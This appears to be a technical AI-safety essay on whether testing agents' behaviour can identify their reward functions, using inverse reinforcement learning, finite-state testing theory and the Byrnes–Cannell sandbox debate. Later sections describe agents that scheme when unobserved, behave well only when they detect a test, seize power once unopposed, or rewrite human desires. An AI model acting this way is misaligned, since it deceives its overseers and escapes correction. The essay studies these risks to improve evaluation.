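| Other changes that keep the best actions best | Yes | No | Not in general | Not in general |

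Redistribution can't occur if rewards depend only on the situation and the action, but potential shaping still introduces a dependence on dynamics. A reward that ignores outcomes cannot contain γΦ(s′), so the researcher has to replace that term with its average under the test world's probabilities. The shaped reward then matches the original in that world but generally not in others.

### When the dynamics change

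Lemma 114 in Skalse and Abate's paper shows how far two reward functions that match in a test world can diverge in a new one. The lemma starts with any reward function R₁, any dynamics for the two worlds, and any number for each combination of situation and action. There is then a second reward function R₂ that has the same average as R₁ for every action in the test world. In the new world, R₂'s average equals the chosen number for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. R₁ and R₂ still agree on average for actions whose probabilities are the same in both worlds.

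In the proof, R₂ has to satisfy two linear equations for each action, one for its average in the test world and one for its average in the new world. The coefficients are the two sets of outcome probabilities. Each set sums to 1, so two different sets can't be multiples of each other, and the equations always have a solution.

Suppose that help relieves a partner 90% of the time in the test world, and that R₁ gives 1 point for relief, or 0.9 on average. In the new world help works only 10% of the time. Let x be the rival's reward for successful help and y its reward for failed help, and choose 8.1 as its average in the new world. The equations are

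0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9
0.1x + 0.9y = 8.1

and their solution is x = 0, y = 9. This agent gets nothing when its partner feels better and 9 points when its help fails. In the test world it helps exactly as readily as the sympathetic agent, because one attempt in ten fails. In the new world it is extremely eager to provide help that doesn't work.

The lemma matters only if redistribution can't be detected from the data. It can't be detected from the behavior of optimal agents, Boltzmann-rational agents or agents with a bonus for variety, or from anything else that can be calculated from Q. But suppose an observer could repeatedly ask the agent which of two short histories it prefers, and the agent's errors followed a Boltzmann pattern with known β. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited answers would determine the reward for every transition that can happen in the test world. These answers would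 identify the agent that likes failed help, but they would not determine the rewards for transitions that can't happen in that world.

The lemma also proves only that a rival exists. Nobody has proposed an instinct that rewards failed help, and it is hard to see why one would evolve. Skalse and Abate note that their framework can handle a restricted set of likely reward functions, such as simple ones, for which the worst case may be less bad.

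Limits on the size of rewards also restrict how much rivals can differ after a small change in the world. Skalse and Abate prove that the worst case is equally bad however slightly the dynamics change, but reaching it through a small change requires enormous rewards. Suppose help works 90% of the time in the test world and 89% in the new one. A rival whose reward averages 0.9 in the test world and −0.9 in the new one would have to give 18.9 points for success and −161.1 for failure. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, a change of one percentage point can shift the average by at most 0.02. Innate circuits can presumably issue only limited rewards, so a large difference between rivals would need a fairly large change in the world.

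### Three reasons to help

Rewards less strange than a liking for failure can also match. Suppose an agent can either wait or help its partner, and helping subtracts 0.3 from its reward. In the test world, help relieves the partner 90% of the time, and the partner shows approval exactly when it is relieved. One candidate has a sympathy reward of 1 for relief, another has an approval reward of 1 for a show of approval, and a third has an act-based reward of 0.9 for helping, regardless of the outcome. Under each candidate, helping yields an average of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and waiting yields 0. All three agents therefore help, and if they make mistakes, they make them equally often.

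The approval reward matches the sympathy reward more closely than the act-based reward does. In the test world, relief and approval always occur together, so the sympathetic agent and the approval-seeking agent get the same reward on every occasion. The act-based agent's reward matches theirs only on average. An experimenter who recorded each reward would see 0.9 every time for the act-based agent and a mixture of ones and zeros for the other two.

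Changing the world separates them:

| World | Sympathy reward | Approval reward | Act-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test world: help works 90% of the time, and relief brings approval | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unseen help: works 90% of the time, but nobody notices | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weak help: works 10% of the time, and relief brings approval | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Useless show: never works, but wins approval 90% of the time | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

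An optimal agent helps where the figure is positive and waits where it is negative. No single new world separates all three candidates, because there are only two possible actions and at least two candidates must choose the same one. Any two of the new worlds together do separate them. For example, given the worlds with unseen help and weak help, the sympathetic agent helps only in the unseen-help world, the approval-seeking agent helps in neither, and the act-based agent helps in both.

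If the agents make mistakes in a known way, their behavior in a single environment can sometimes reveal which reward each one has. Suppose half of all attempts to help bring relief and a fifth win approval. The expected reward for helping is then 0.2 for the agent motivated by sympathy, −0.1 for the one motivated by approval and 0.6 for the one rewarded for the act itself. With β = 5, the three agents help 73%, 38% and 95% of the time.

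Real candidates such as the compassion / spite circuit are harder to separate than these three because they mix motives. An agent whose reward is half the sympathy reward plus half the approval reward also gets 0.6 for helping in the test world. It gets 0.15 for unseen help, −0.2 for weak help and 0.15 for a useless show. It therefore makes the same choices as the purely sympathetic agent in the worlds with unseen help and weak help, and chooses differently only in the world with the useless show, because it also wants approval.

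The unseen-help test also assumes that approval reward requires actual approval. In Byrnes's account, imagined thanks count too. If they were worth 0.4 on average, the approval-seeking agent would gain a net 0.1 from unseen help, so it would help just as the other two do.

### Fixing the reward with several environments

A new environment is useful because it changes the probabilities in the equations that rival rewards must satisfy. In a simulated society, an experimenter can create one by changing the partners, because their behavior is part of the dynamics each agent faces. For instance, an agent whose partners never show approval has the same incentives as one that helps unseen.

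Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can choose an agent's environments can recover its reward function up to an added constant. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed that two environments can be enough. They assumed that agents get a bonus for varying their actions, and that the same reward function, which depends only on the situation and the action, applies in both environments.

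Within one environment, for any choice of a value for each situation, there is provably exactly one reward function that fits the behavior. The behavior therefore leaves as many quantities undetermined as there are situations. Adding a second environment with different dynamics or a different discount factor leaves only a constant undetermined, provided that the pair meets a condition called value-distinguishing.

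The gate world shows how this works. Suppose a rival reward function matches the true one when a push opens the gate with probability 0.8. It must then differ from the true one by γ times the average potential after the action, minus the current potential Φ(s). To match with a sticking gate as well, where a push works with probability 0.1, the same difference must also come from some potential Ψ under the new probabilities. Waiting changes nothing in either world, so with γ = 0.9 the difference for waiting is −0.1Φ(s) in one and −0.1Ψ(s) in the other. The two potentials are therefore equal. For a push while the partner is stuck, the two worlds then agree only if

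0.8Φ(free) + 0.2Φ(stuck) = 0.1Φ(free) + 0.9Φ(stuck)

which means that Φ(free) = Φ(stuck). The potential is the same everywhere, and all it can do is add a constant to every reward. Two gates are enough.

For larger worlds, *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into one that a computer can easily check, using the rank of a matrix. The matrix stacks one block of rows for each action a, with I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side in each block. Here T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and I is the identity matrix. With N situations, behavior fixes the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2N − 1, meaning that 2N − 1 of its rows are linearly independent.

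Rolland and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated examples, each with 18 situations and 5 actions, and all had the required rank of 35. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 squares from two versions that differed only in how much randomness affected the agent's moves. Changing only the discount factor also worked.

Meeting the condition helps little if the environments are nearly the same. A second gate that opens with probability 0.79 also satisfies it, but the last step of the argument becomes 0.01Φ(free) = 0.01Φ(stuck) instead of 0.7Φ(free) = 0.7Φ(stuck). Small errors in the measured behavior would overwhelm terms this small. In a related result, Rolland and colleagues prove that when an observer has to estimate the dynamics, the matrix must satisfy the rank condition by a margin that grows with the estimation error. An experimenter knows exactly how the gate works, but has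 to estimate how the other agents in a simulated society will respond.

These positive results also depend on the assumption that rewards don't depend on outcomes. The agent that gets 9 points for a rescue and the agent that gets 1 point per step of freedom behave alike with every gate, as long as they share a discount factor of 0.9. This doesn't contradict the two-gate argument, because a reward for a successful push depends on the outcome. But an experimenter who allows such rewards would have to vary the agents' discount factor as well as their environment.

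### Concern for things the agent cannot affect

Some differences remain however many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for worlds with an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its current value and never on the agent's actions or anything else. Weather is an obvious example. Suppose an agent gets a reward of g(w) whenever the weather is w. This adds the expected value of

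g(w₀) + γg(w₁) + γ²g(w₂) + …

to its total, and the amount is the same for every policy. The agent may love sunshine, hate it or not care, and it will behave the same way. Environments with different climates don't help, since the agent can't change the weather in any of them.

Concern for others can be invisible for the same reason. Suppose a simulated world contains people on a distant island. One candidate makes agents suffer when the islanders suffer, another leaves them indifferent, and a third makes them enjoy it. If no agent can ever affect the island, all three candidates produce the same behavior. They produce different behavior once an agent gains enough power to affect the island, as the winner might in Cannell's final test.

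An observer may still be able to predict behavior without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that any reward function that fits two known environments also leads to optimal behavior in a third exactly when observing an agent in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent around, which has 400 states, counting wind direction. The reward never became identifiable, but after they had observed agents under four wind distributions, observing more agents added no information, and a recovered reward produced the right policy under a new distribution. They conjecture that the number of distributions needed is linked to the number of wind directions.

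Their other test was an economic model of a firm that invests while its productivity varies randomly. The model also has 400 situations, so identification requires a rank of 799, but the matrix had a rank of only 552. Observing the firm under two mild levels of randomness was still enough to predict its behavior under a much higher one. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could identify the weights exactly.

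The wind experiment is encouraging for a new world that resembles the tested ones. It wouldn't apply to a world where the agent can control the wind. The agent's behavior there would reveal how much it cares about wind, so the condition would fail. The list of known quantities helps only if it includes the right ones. A researcher who lists relief and effort but leaves out approval can get a precise but wrong answer.

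### Carrying a reward into a new environment

Economists reached similar results earlier, while inferring people's preferences from sequences of choices. Kang (2026) shows in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the economists' standard model is mathematically equivalent to the usual model in inverse reinforcement learning. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that choices in one environment determine the reward only up to a potential.

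Their remedy was to assume that the observer already knows the reward for one action, called the anchor, in every situation. The observer can then infer the difference in Q between the anchor and any other action from how often the agent chooses each. The anchor's known reward fixes the overall level of Q, which lets the observer calculate every other reward. In John Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, and the cost of a new engine is part of the model.

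Setting the reward for waiting to zero in every situation changes the motive in the gate world, although waiting seems a natural anchor for social instincts. The sympathetic agent gets 1 point per step while it waits beside a free partner, so zero is wrong there. To make the zeros fit the behavior, the calculation has to use a potential of 10 for a free partner. The reward for a push while the partner is stuck then becomes −2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.2, and the agent gets no reward for the partner being free. This is an act-based reward of 7.2 per push, less 2 for effort. In the original world it reproduces the sympathetic agent's behavior exactly, including its mistakes. With the sticking gate, the sympathetic agent gives up, while an agent with the recovered reward keeps pushing.

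Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which behavior the model can represent. That is right for the environment that supplied the data, but a wrong anchor leads to wrong predictions once the dynamics change.

The same choice affects newer work on transfer. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how to learn a reward from behavior in one environment and use it to train a policy for another with different dynamics or a different discount factor. They state that the reward to transfer is defined only after someone chooses a normalization. They then compare two methods. The simpler one estimates the reward first and then solves for the best policy in the new environment. The other solves both problems together, which removes the leading effect of one kind of error in the first environment.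 They prove this and support it with experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment. The joint method estimates the normalized reward's consequences more accurately, but it can't establish whether waiting beside a free partner is really worth nothing.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method, tries to separate reward from potential using the data. According to Kang's analysis, it succeeds only if the reward depends only on the situation, each action has a certain outcome, the data cover a suitably connected set of situations, and training reaches its exact solution. The first condition assumes, before anyone has looked at the data, that rewards are not act-based. That may be reasonable for some instincts, but the behavior hasn't confirmed it.

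More data gives a more precise estimate of the recoverable part of the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when the reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed runs. Unlike their 2024 results on recovering such weights, the new ones don't require the data to cover every situation. But their measure of error ignores any change in the weights that has no effect on behavior. In the helping example, moving weight from relief to approval is such a change as long as the two always occur together, so more runs in that test world would not reduce the uncertainty about the agent's balance between sympathy and approval.

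## Situations that a finite test does not reach

Rival specifications that behave alike in one world can behave differently when the dynamics change, but someone has to run the agents in the changed world to see the difference. Nobody can run them in every world. In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, proved a theorem about what any limited set of runs can't determine. He studied sequential machines, which take one input at a time, give an output, and move to a new internal state that depends on the input and the current state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs but can't look inside.

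Moore proved that for any finite state machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results but behaves differently in another experiment. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, a second machine can copy the first for N inputs and then do something else. For example, an agent that helps its partner on the first 10,000 occasions and then stops will pass every test that ends by the 10,000th.

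### Testing with a limit on complexity

The second machine in this argument has to count its inputs, which takes internal states, so a limit on the number of states also limits how long a difference can stay hidden. If two machines have 100 states in total and ever behave differently, some sequence of at most 99 inputs will reveal the difference.

Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, turned this idea into a procedure for checking the control logic of software. The tester knows one machine, which has n states, and must rely on human judgment to estimate m, the largest number of states the second machine could have. Each test takes the known machine through one of its transitions, adds up to m − n arbitrary inputs, and ends with a sequence that helps tell the known machine's states apart. Chow proves that the two machines are equivalent if they respond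 alike to all these tests, provided that the second machine has no more than m states and both accept the same inputs.

The number of tests rises steeply with the estimate. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), it grows in proportion to n² × iᵉ⁺¹, where i is the number of possible inputs and e = m − n is the number of extra states. Suppose the known agent has 10 states and 5 possible inputs. If the rival has no extra states, the formula gives 500 tests. Five extra states raise this to about 1.6 million, and ten raise it to about 4.9 billion. A small difference between agents can add ten states. As Vaandrager and Melse point out, one more yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so an agent that also remembers whether anyone is watching could have 20 states where the known agent has 10.

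Their own work replaces the limit on the number of states with a limit on distance, assuming that every state of the unknown machine lies within k inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. For a model of the FreeBSD operating system's internet connection software, with 55 states and 13 inputs, setting k = 2 covers machines with up to 9,309 states. Several standard test methods already catch every fault in this larger class. This helps when faults lie close to ordinary use. But if two social agents differ only after one has spent years gaining power, the difference may lie thousands of inputs away from any state the tester knew how to reach.

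Someone testing social instincts has some advantages over Moore's experimenter. They can return a simulated agent to exactly the same starting state as often as necessary, and they wrote its reward function. But the agent's behavior also depends on what it has learned, and a network with only 1,000 on-off memory units can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, a 302-digit number that is far too large for anyone to run Chow's tests. The condition that both machines accept the same inputs is also a problem, because an agent that leaves the simulation will meet things that no simulated agent saw.

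### Ten thousand trials without a difference

In practice, experimenters test a sample of situations. Suppose one puts agents with two candidates into the same 10,000 situations, chosen independently, and gives both agents the same random numbers, so that identical agents would always make identical choices. The two never differ. If they really differ in a proportion p of such situations, the probability of this result is

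(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The experimenter can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agents differ in at most about 3 situations in 10,000. This still allows 300 differences in a million choices. To lower the limit to one in a million, the experimenter would need about 3 million situations without a difference.

The limit applies only where each kind of situation comes up as often as it did in the test. Suppose one test situation in 100,000 lets an agent take over its village, and the two candidates always differ there and nowhere else. A test of 10,000 situations then has a 90% chance of showing no difference. If an agent outside the test gets this opportunity in one situation out of 100, the candidates will differ 1% of the time, which is more than 30 times the limit the experimenter correctly calculated for the test's mix of situations.

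An experimenter who knows which rare situations matter can stage them. But for social instincts, it is especially hard to stage situations in which the agent no longer needs anyone or does not expect anyone to judge it.

### While agents depend on one another

Almost any aim is easier to achieve with allies, skills, resources and a good reputation, so agents with different aims tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, and Byrnes's remark about a thousand reward functions relies on it.

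A small model shows how long that can last. An agent lives in a village where everyone shares food, and sharing brings it 3 points a day. It can instead seize the whole store, which brings 10 points a day, but after each seizure the villagers manage to expel it with probability q. An expelled agent gets nothing more. With a discount factor of 0.9, sharing forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Let V be the value of seizing the store every day until expelled. Then

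V = 10 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × V

which gives V = 10/(0.1 + 0.9q). If the villagers always succeed, V is 10. If they succeed half the time, V is about 18. V exceeds 30 only when q is below about 0.26.

A purely selfish agent therefore shares its food every day as long as the villagers have more than a 26% chance of expelling a thief. A sympathetic agent shares whatever that chance is, if it minds its neighbors' hunger more than it values the extra food. In a simulation where the villagers can expel a thief at least half the time, the two agents make the same choices forever, so extra runs won't distinguish them. To do that, the experimenter has to make the agent stronger or the villagers weaker.

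Selfish behavior in a young agent may be a stage of development, just as good behavior may be strategic. Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes agents that start out increasing their own empowerment, because they need some such goal to learn at all, and shift to empowering others as they mature. If the shift comes too soon, they may learn too little about the world and about others, and if it comes too late, they may already be powerful and selfish. Cannell expects altruism scores to go up and down as the agents develop, and he warns against rejecting a design because its young agents are selfish.

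### Staging great power

Cannell's final test, in which one agent gains power over its whole world, is meant to create the case where q is zero. But each world has to contain a whole society and produces only one decisive choice. If 100 worlds run to the end and no winner betrays the others, the 95% upper limit on the rate of betrayal is still about 3%.

To save computation, Cannell suggests branching off copies of informative worlds and ending the uninformative ones. An experimenter could also use branching to replay the final choice many times from one saved world, with small changes, but every trial would involve the same winner with the same upbringing.

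Realism is harder to improve. In a fantasy world, magic has to represent every kind of power that an AI might have outside the simulation. Cannell lists spells that would correspond to nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and uploading minds into computers. This approach helps only with powers that the designers think to include.

A finite test might not include situations where an AI can change what other people want. Byrnes imagines an AI that tries to give humanity as many future options as possible. For years it helps people gain knowledge and resources, as a kinder AI would. Then it learns to upload human minds, and during the upload it deletes their desire for anything except more options, because people who want friendship or beauty will give up options to get them. He concludes that good decisions now are not enough to show that the AI's motive is right.

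Cannell answers that an AI with a conservative idea of who "humanity" is would not alter people that much. He also suggests giving it the goal of making people as empowered as possible by a fixed date, such as 2048, so that its goal would not depend on how they used their options afterwards. Byrnes accepts that this version avoids the specific problem he raised. But a test would distinguish the safer design from the dangerous one only if the simulated agents could rewrite one another's desires.

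### Simulated agents who expect an afterlife

Cannell's worry about religion applies even to agents with very little faith. In an earlier example, helping a partner lowered the agent's score by 0.3 points. Suppose a purely selfish agent believes there is a 1% chance that a god will reward each good deed after death, and that the reward is worth 100 points to it today. Helping then has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the agent helps even if nobody in its world is watching and its partner can never repay it. A secret opportunity to help therefore no longer separates sympathy from self-interest, as it should.

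Cannell considers this a bigger problem than agents hacking their way out of the simulation. He thinks it may be hard to avoid because human societies have so often believed in judgment after death. He says even the earliest religions included an afterlife with some moral judgment, and he sees the success of the Abrahamic faiths as a sign that such beliefs spread well. His main counterexamples are the Greek philosophers, who explored many alternatives, and Confucianism, in which the afterlife matters little.

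He proposes that human writers, with help from language models, give each simulated world a ready-made and reasonably consistent set of beliefs. An afterlife that continues ordinary life would do no harm. His example of judgment that has little to do with altruism is Aztec religion, in which people killed by lightning or drowning went to a special paradise, and warriors who died in battle accompanied the sun. Drowning is a good criterion because nobody can meet it by being kind. Death in battle is less good because an agent seeking a place beside the sun could look self-sacrificing.

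These remedies conflict with other parts of the design. Cannell would prefer atheistic agents, but he notes that atheism came late in human history and may need the support of experimental science. His worlds are low-tech so that agents won't develop the concept of a simulation, which also deprives them of much of that science. The designers also have to keep intelligent agents from concluding that unseen judges exist, even though that conclusion is true. Human observers score the agents' conduct, and Cannell suggests storing the agents and perhaps reviving them later, with the aligned ones joining human society.

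### Rewards that depend on visible behavior

Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that agents can also learn from experience that what matters is whether anyone catches them. He calls a reinforcement learning (RL) reward function behaviorist if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, not on what the agent is thinking.

Suppose a supervisor subtracts 10 points whenever he sees an agent steal. If he sees every theft, "stealing costs 10 points" and "getting caught costs 10 points" fit the agent's experience equally well. But no supervisor sees everything, and once the agent has stolen a few times without a penalty, only the second rule fits. Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn that rule, behave well under supervision, and look for chances to misbehave unseen.

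One possible remedy is to stage fake opportunities for misbehavior, known as honeypots, and punish agents that take them. Byrnes doubts that this changes what an agent wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished after several escape attempts. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to drive the prisoners to a country that won't send them back. The prisoner has learned only which attempts fail. If punishment had removed his wish to escape, he would sit in the empty prison and wait for the police. Byrnes still recommends honeypots as a check, but not as the main way to make an AI safe.

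Byrnes considers the objection that learning favors simple rules, and "don't steal" is simpler than "don't steal unless you can get away with it". He replies that a game-playing program can easily learn a rule with an exception, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. Another objection is that AI assistants could help the supervisor and improve along with the agent. Byrnes grants that this could keep the agent from drifting as far toward deception, but says the supervisor would still miss some misbehavior. He also admits that his argument isn't conclusive, since learning algorithms often miss strategies that would earn more reward.

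Byrnes thinks human social drives are not behaviorist, because the innate circuits respond partly to a person's own thoughts. Someone who plans a secret theft can feel bad while planning it, before others can see anything. If he is right, the compassion / spite circuit differs from the other candidates described earlier, an act-based reward and a reward for a happy squeak, which are both behaviorist. All three could still produce honest agents in a village where thefts are always discovered. However, Byrnes says he has not yet explained in detail how his argument fails for rewards that depend on thoughts. Such rewards aren't automatically safe either. He thinks that curiosity, which is one of them, makes an AI harder to align.

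The shortcut of feeding a partner's stored happiness number straight into the compassion / spite circuit would hide this difference, because the reward would then depend only on the state of the simulated world, which makes it behaviorist. The agent also could not fool the circuit, because the number is always correct, so it would never have a chance to learn the difference between making its partner happy and making its partner look happy. Outside the simulation, a circuit that relied on smiles instead would reward an agent for making people smile by any means.

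### Evaluation awareness

An agent can behave differently in a test without believing in a god or a supervisor. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines an agent generally as evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on some information it receives that is correlated with the test, such as the style of the questions or the layout of a room. The correlation only has to be greater than zero.

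The definition includes two quite different cases. One agent may have learned to rely on some feature that was always present in the test, and fail without it. This agent needn't have any concept of being tested. Another may pursue one aim when it sees signs of a test and a different aim when it doesn't. The two agents look the same during the test.

Santos-Grueiro then proves a conditional impossibility result for tests that use only behavior. It has three assumptions:

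- The evaluator observes the agent in only a finite set of interaction histories.
- The possible agents include some whose behavior depends on Z.
- At least two of the possible agents behave identically in all the observed histories and differently in others.

Under these assumptions, the two agents are behaviorally indistinguishable in E. The probability of each observed history depends on the evaluator's inputs, the distribution of Z during the test, and the agent's choices. All three are the same for both agents, so each history has the same probability under either agent.

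The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that the two agents behave identically throughout the test. It follows almost immediately that the test can't tell them apart, and the proof doesn't need the second assumption. Evaluation awareness makes such pairs easier to find. An agent that responds to signs of a test can behave well in every tested situation and badly in the same situation when those signs are missing. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the signs are there each time.

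Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result, and Chow's theorem identifies a case where it doesn't apply. If the evaluator knows a limit on the agents' internal states and runs all the tests that this limit requires, no two agents can satisfy the third assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether two *plausible* social-instinct specifications form a pair to which it applies, and finding out requires studying the candidates.

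A second result limits how much an agent's behavior can change between test and deployment. Let I be the mutual information, in bits, between everything the agent observes and whether it is in the test, assuming that test and deployment are equally likely beforehand. Then the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

√(2I)

If I = 0.005, the limit is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. This is a strict requirement, because even the best guesser, given the same observations, would recognize the test correctly at most 55% of the time. Keeping the difference below a tenth of a percentage point would require an I of about 0.0000005.

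Hiding the test from an agent is therefore not enough to make I small. A Cannell agent that grew up among wizards doesn't know it is in a simulation, but anyone who saw what it sees could tell that this isn't a world with cars and computers. I is then a full bit, and because √2 is greater than 1, the formula allows any change in behavior. The bound is useful only when test and deployment look almost the same to the agent, and Cannell deliberately makes them look different.

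### The exchange between Byrnes and Cannell

Byrnes and Cannell have argued about this for some time. Byrnes strongly favors testing AGI designs in a sandbox before anyone deploys them. He wants people to start building secure, easy-to-use sandbox software now, and to work out which tests to run. But he says passing the tests would not make a design safe. He worries that the same initial code, with the same learning algorithm and innate drives, could grow into a well-behaved agent in the sandbox and a dangerous one in the real world because the two would have different experiences.

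Cannell agrees that a sandbox isn't enough. Similarly, ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, let researchers measure progress in computer vision, but someone still had to invent a program that could recognize images. He thinks the gap between sandbox and reality is manageable if the simulated worlds are varied enough to cover what is likely to happen in the near future. He expects this to be easier in one respect than simulating a nuclear weapon, where small errors in the physics can ruin the result. He argues that intelligence and altruism work in much the same way in worlds with very different physics.

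Byrnes asks whether the sandbox would contain real people. If not, the agents would meet humans for the first time after deployment, which is a big change. If so, somebody has to keep those people safe. Cannell says humans might take part early on but aren't essential. In his view, the agents should learn to serve the values of many kinds of beings in many situations, so that human values are just one more case. Designs that do this reliably could learn human values in the real world, and he thinks deploying them would be about as safe as bringing new humans into the world.

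Byrnes doubts that recognizing other agents is a simple, universal skill. He thinks an AGI that devoted itself to empowering animatronic robots would be making a mistake. Cannell replies that people's concern for animals and imaginary beings suggests that human altruism comes from a very general mechanism, perhaps an overly general one. This supports Cannell's view that altruism can extend to unfamiliar beings, but also Byrnes's view that it can extend to the wrong ones.

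In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes distinguishes two ways to use a sandbox. In the first, researchers have strong theoretical reasons to expect a design to be safe, and they use the sandbox to check the theory. He cites Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to prove mathematically that an AGI is safe as the extreme case, though he doubts it will succeed. In the second, researchers don't know whether a design will work, so they keep adjusting and retesting it until it passes. He treats these as ends of a continuum and wants to get as close as possible to the first. Cannell answers that the first may be ideal but that people mostly have to settle for the second, and that deep learning advanced mainly through tinkering. Byrnes thinks Cannell underrates his own plan, which already includes specific ideas about how altruism arises and how it could fail.

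Byrnes worries about trial and error because sandboxes differ from reality in many ways. Keeping agents ignorant of computers is an excellent way to stop them from escaping, but it also guarantees a large change when they enter a world full of computers. Cannell compares this change to the difference between being born in the year 0 and being born in 2000, which seems to have had little effect on how altruistic people are. He adds that the sandboxes can include analogies to technological concepts.

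The comparison is a reasonable argument that human altruism survives big cultural changes. But both groups have the same innate circuits, so it is much weaker evidence about a rival specification that only matched human behavior in the sandbox, such as one that rewards approval alone where people have a mixture of approval and sympathy. People born in 2000 also didn't gain the ability to copy themselves or rewrite other people's desires, which an AGI might.

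### What each side would need to show

Cannell needs evidence that altruism in one set of worlds predicts altruism in others. He hopes that many runs will lead to what he calls alignment scaling theories, which would predict how a design behaves as it becomes more capable and leaves the sandbox. A fair trial would use worlds that played no part in developing the design. If a design behaved well in all of 59 such worlds, each built independently, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate in worlds of that kind was below about 5%. Running one world 59 times wouldn't support this conclusion, because the sample would contain only one world.

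The tested worlds would have to include the hardest ones, with beings unlike any the agents had met and winners who had nothing to fear from the losers. The designers would also have to choose the worlds without favoring situations where they already expected success. Even then, the limit would hold only for the kinds of worlds that human designers think of.

Moore's theorem already shows that failure is possible for any machine, so Byrnes's case needs something more specific. He would have to describe a plausible candidate that passes a wide range of sandbox tests but goes wrong outside them, and say what triggers the change. The trigger he most suspects is an agent's first understanding of computation. The agent could then see its world, its own mind and perhaps its judges in new terms, and its old concepts of a person or of help might no longer apply in the same way.

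Researchers could look for this effect in agents too weak to be dangerous by introducing a simple analogy to computation late in a run and checking whether candidates that had behaved alike begin to differ. If they still behaved alike, the result would favor Cannell only modestly, because weak agents might not grasp what the new idea implies. Capable agents would give better evidence, but an agent that understands computers is also the kind most likely to try to escape. Byrnes therefore thinks that sandbox tests cannot yet cover all the remaining ways to fail. He treats the tests as extra protection on top of other reasons to expect an AGI to be safe.

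## How learning hides differences between circuits

An innate circuit issues rewards rather than choosing actions. The agent learns from those rewards and acts on what it has learned. In the test world of the helping example, the sympathetic agent and the approval-seeking agent always got the same reward. If both start with the same network and the same random numbers, they make the same updates and end up with identical networks, so inspecting the networks couldn't show which circuit had trained which agent.

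Suppose the experimenter now freezes both networks and moves the agents to the world where nobody notices help. The agents still behave identically, there and in every other world. They behaved differently in the earlier calculation because it gave each agent the best policy for the new world under its own reward function, and a frozen agent never learns that policy.

### Frozen agents and continual learners

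Machine learning engineers often freeze a network after training and deploy it unchanged. Brains keep learning, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to do the same. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he describes two learning algorithms that run throughout life. One updates beliefs. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda knows a new fact but wants the same things as before. The other uses the reward function to update desires. A person who enjoys a new activity wants to do it again, and a depressed person who no longer enjoys an old one may lose the desire for it.

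*Social drives 1* defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. A desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward, so two continual learners with identical desires can come to desire different things once their circuits start to reward different things. An experimenter who stops the agents from learning before moving them, perhaps to make the runs easier to compare, also prevents this change.

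### A desire that fades

Suppose an approval-driven agent has learned to value helping at 0.9, and helping costs it 0.3. After each episode in which it helps, it updates the value by the rule

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × reward

and it helps as long as the value is above 0.3. Then it moves to a world where nobody sees it help. The reward is now zero, so each episode multiplies the value by 0.9. The value is still 0.314 before the 11th episode but only 0.282 before the 12th. The agent helps 11 times and then stops.

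A sympathetic agent keeps its value near 0.9 because its help still brings relief. In a test of ten episodes, both it and the approval-driven agent would help every time. The slower the agent learns, the longer the test must be. If each unrewarded episode lowered the value by 1% instead of 10%, the approval-driven agent would help 110 times before stopping.

Imagined approval can permanently hide the difference between circuits. If imagining a partner's thanks brings a reward of 0.5, the value of helping falls toward 0.5 and stays there, so the agent never stops helping. But imagined approval may weaken as the agent repeatedly meets partners who show no gratitude. If it starts at 0.5 and loses 1% per episode, the agent helps 62 times before stopping.

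| Value of helping before episode | 1 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 50 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 0.90 | about 0.90 | about 0.90 | about 0.90 | about 0.90 | Never stops |
| Approval, nothing imagined | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 | Stops after 11 |
| Approval, imagined thanks worth 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.50 | Never stops |
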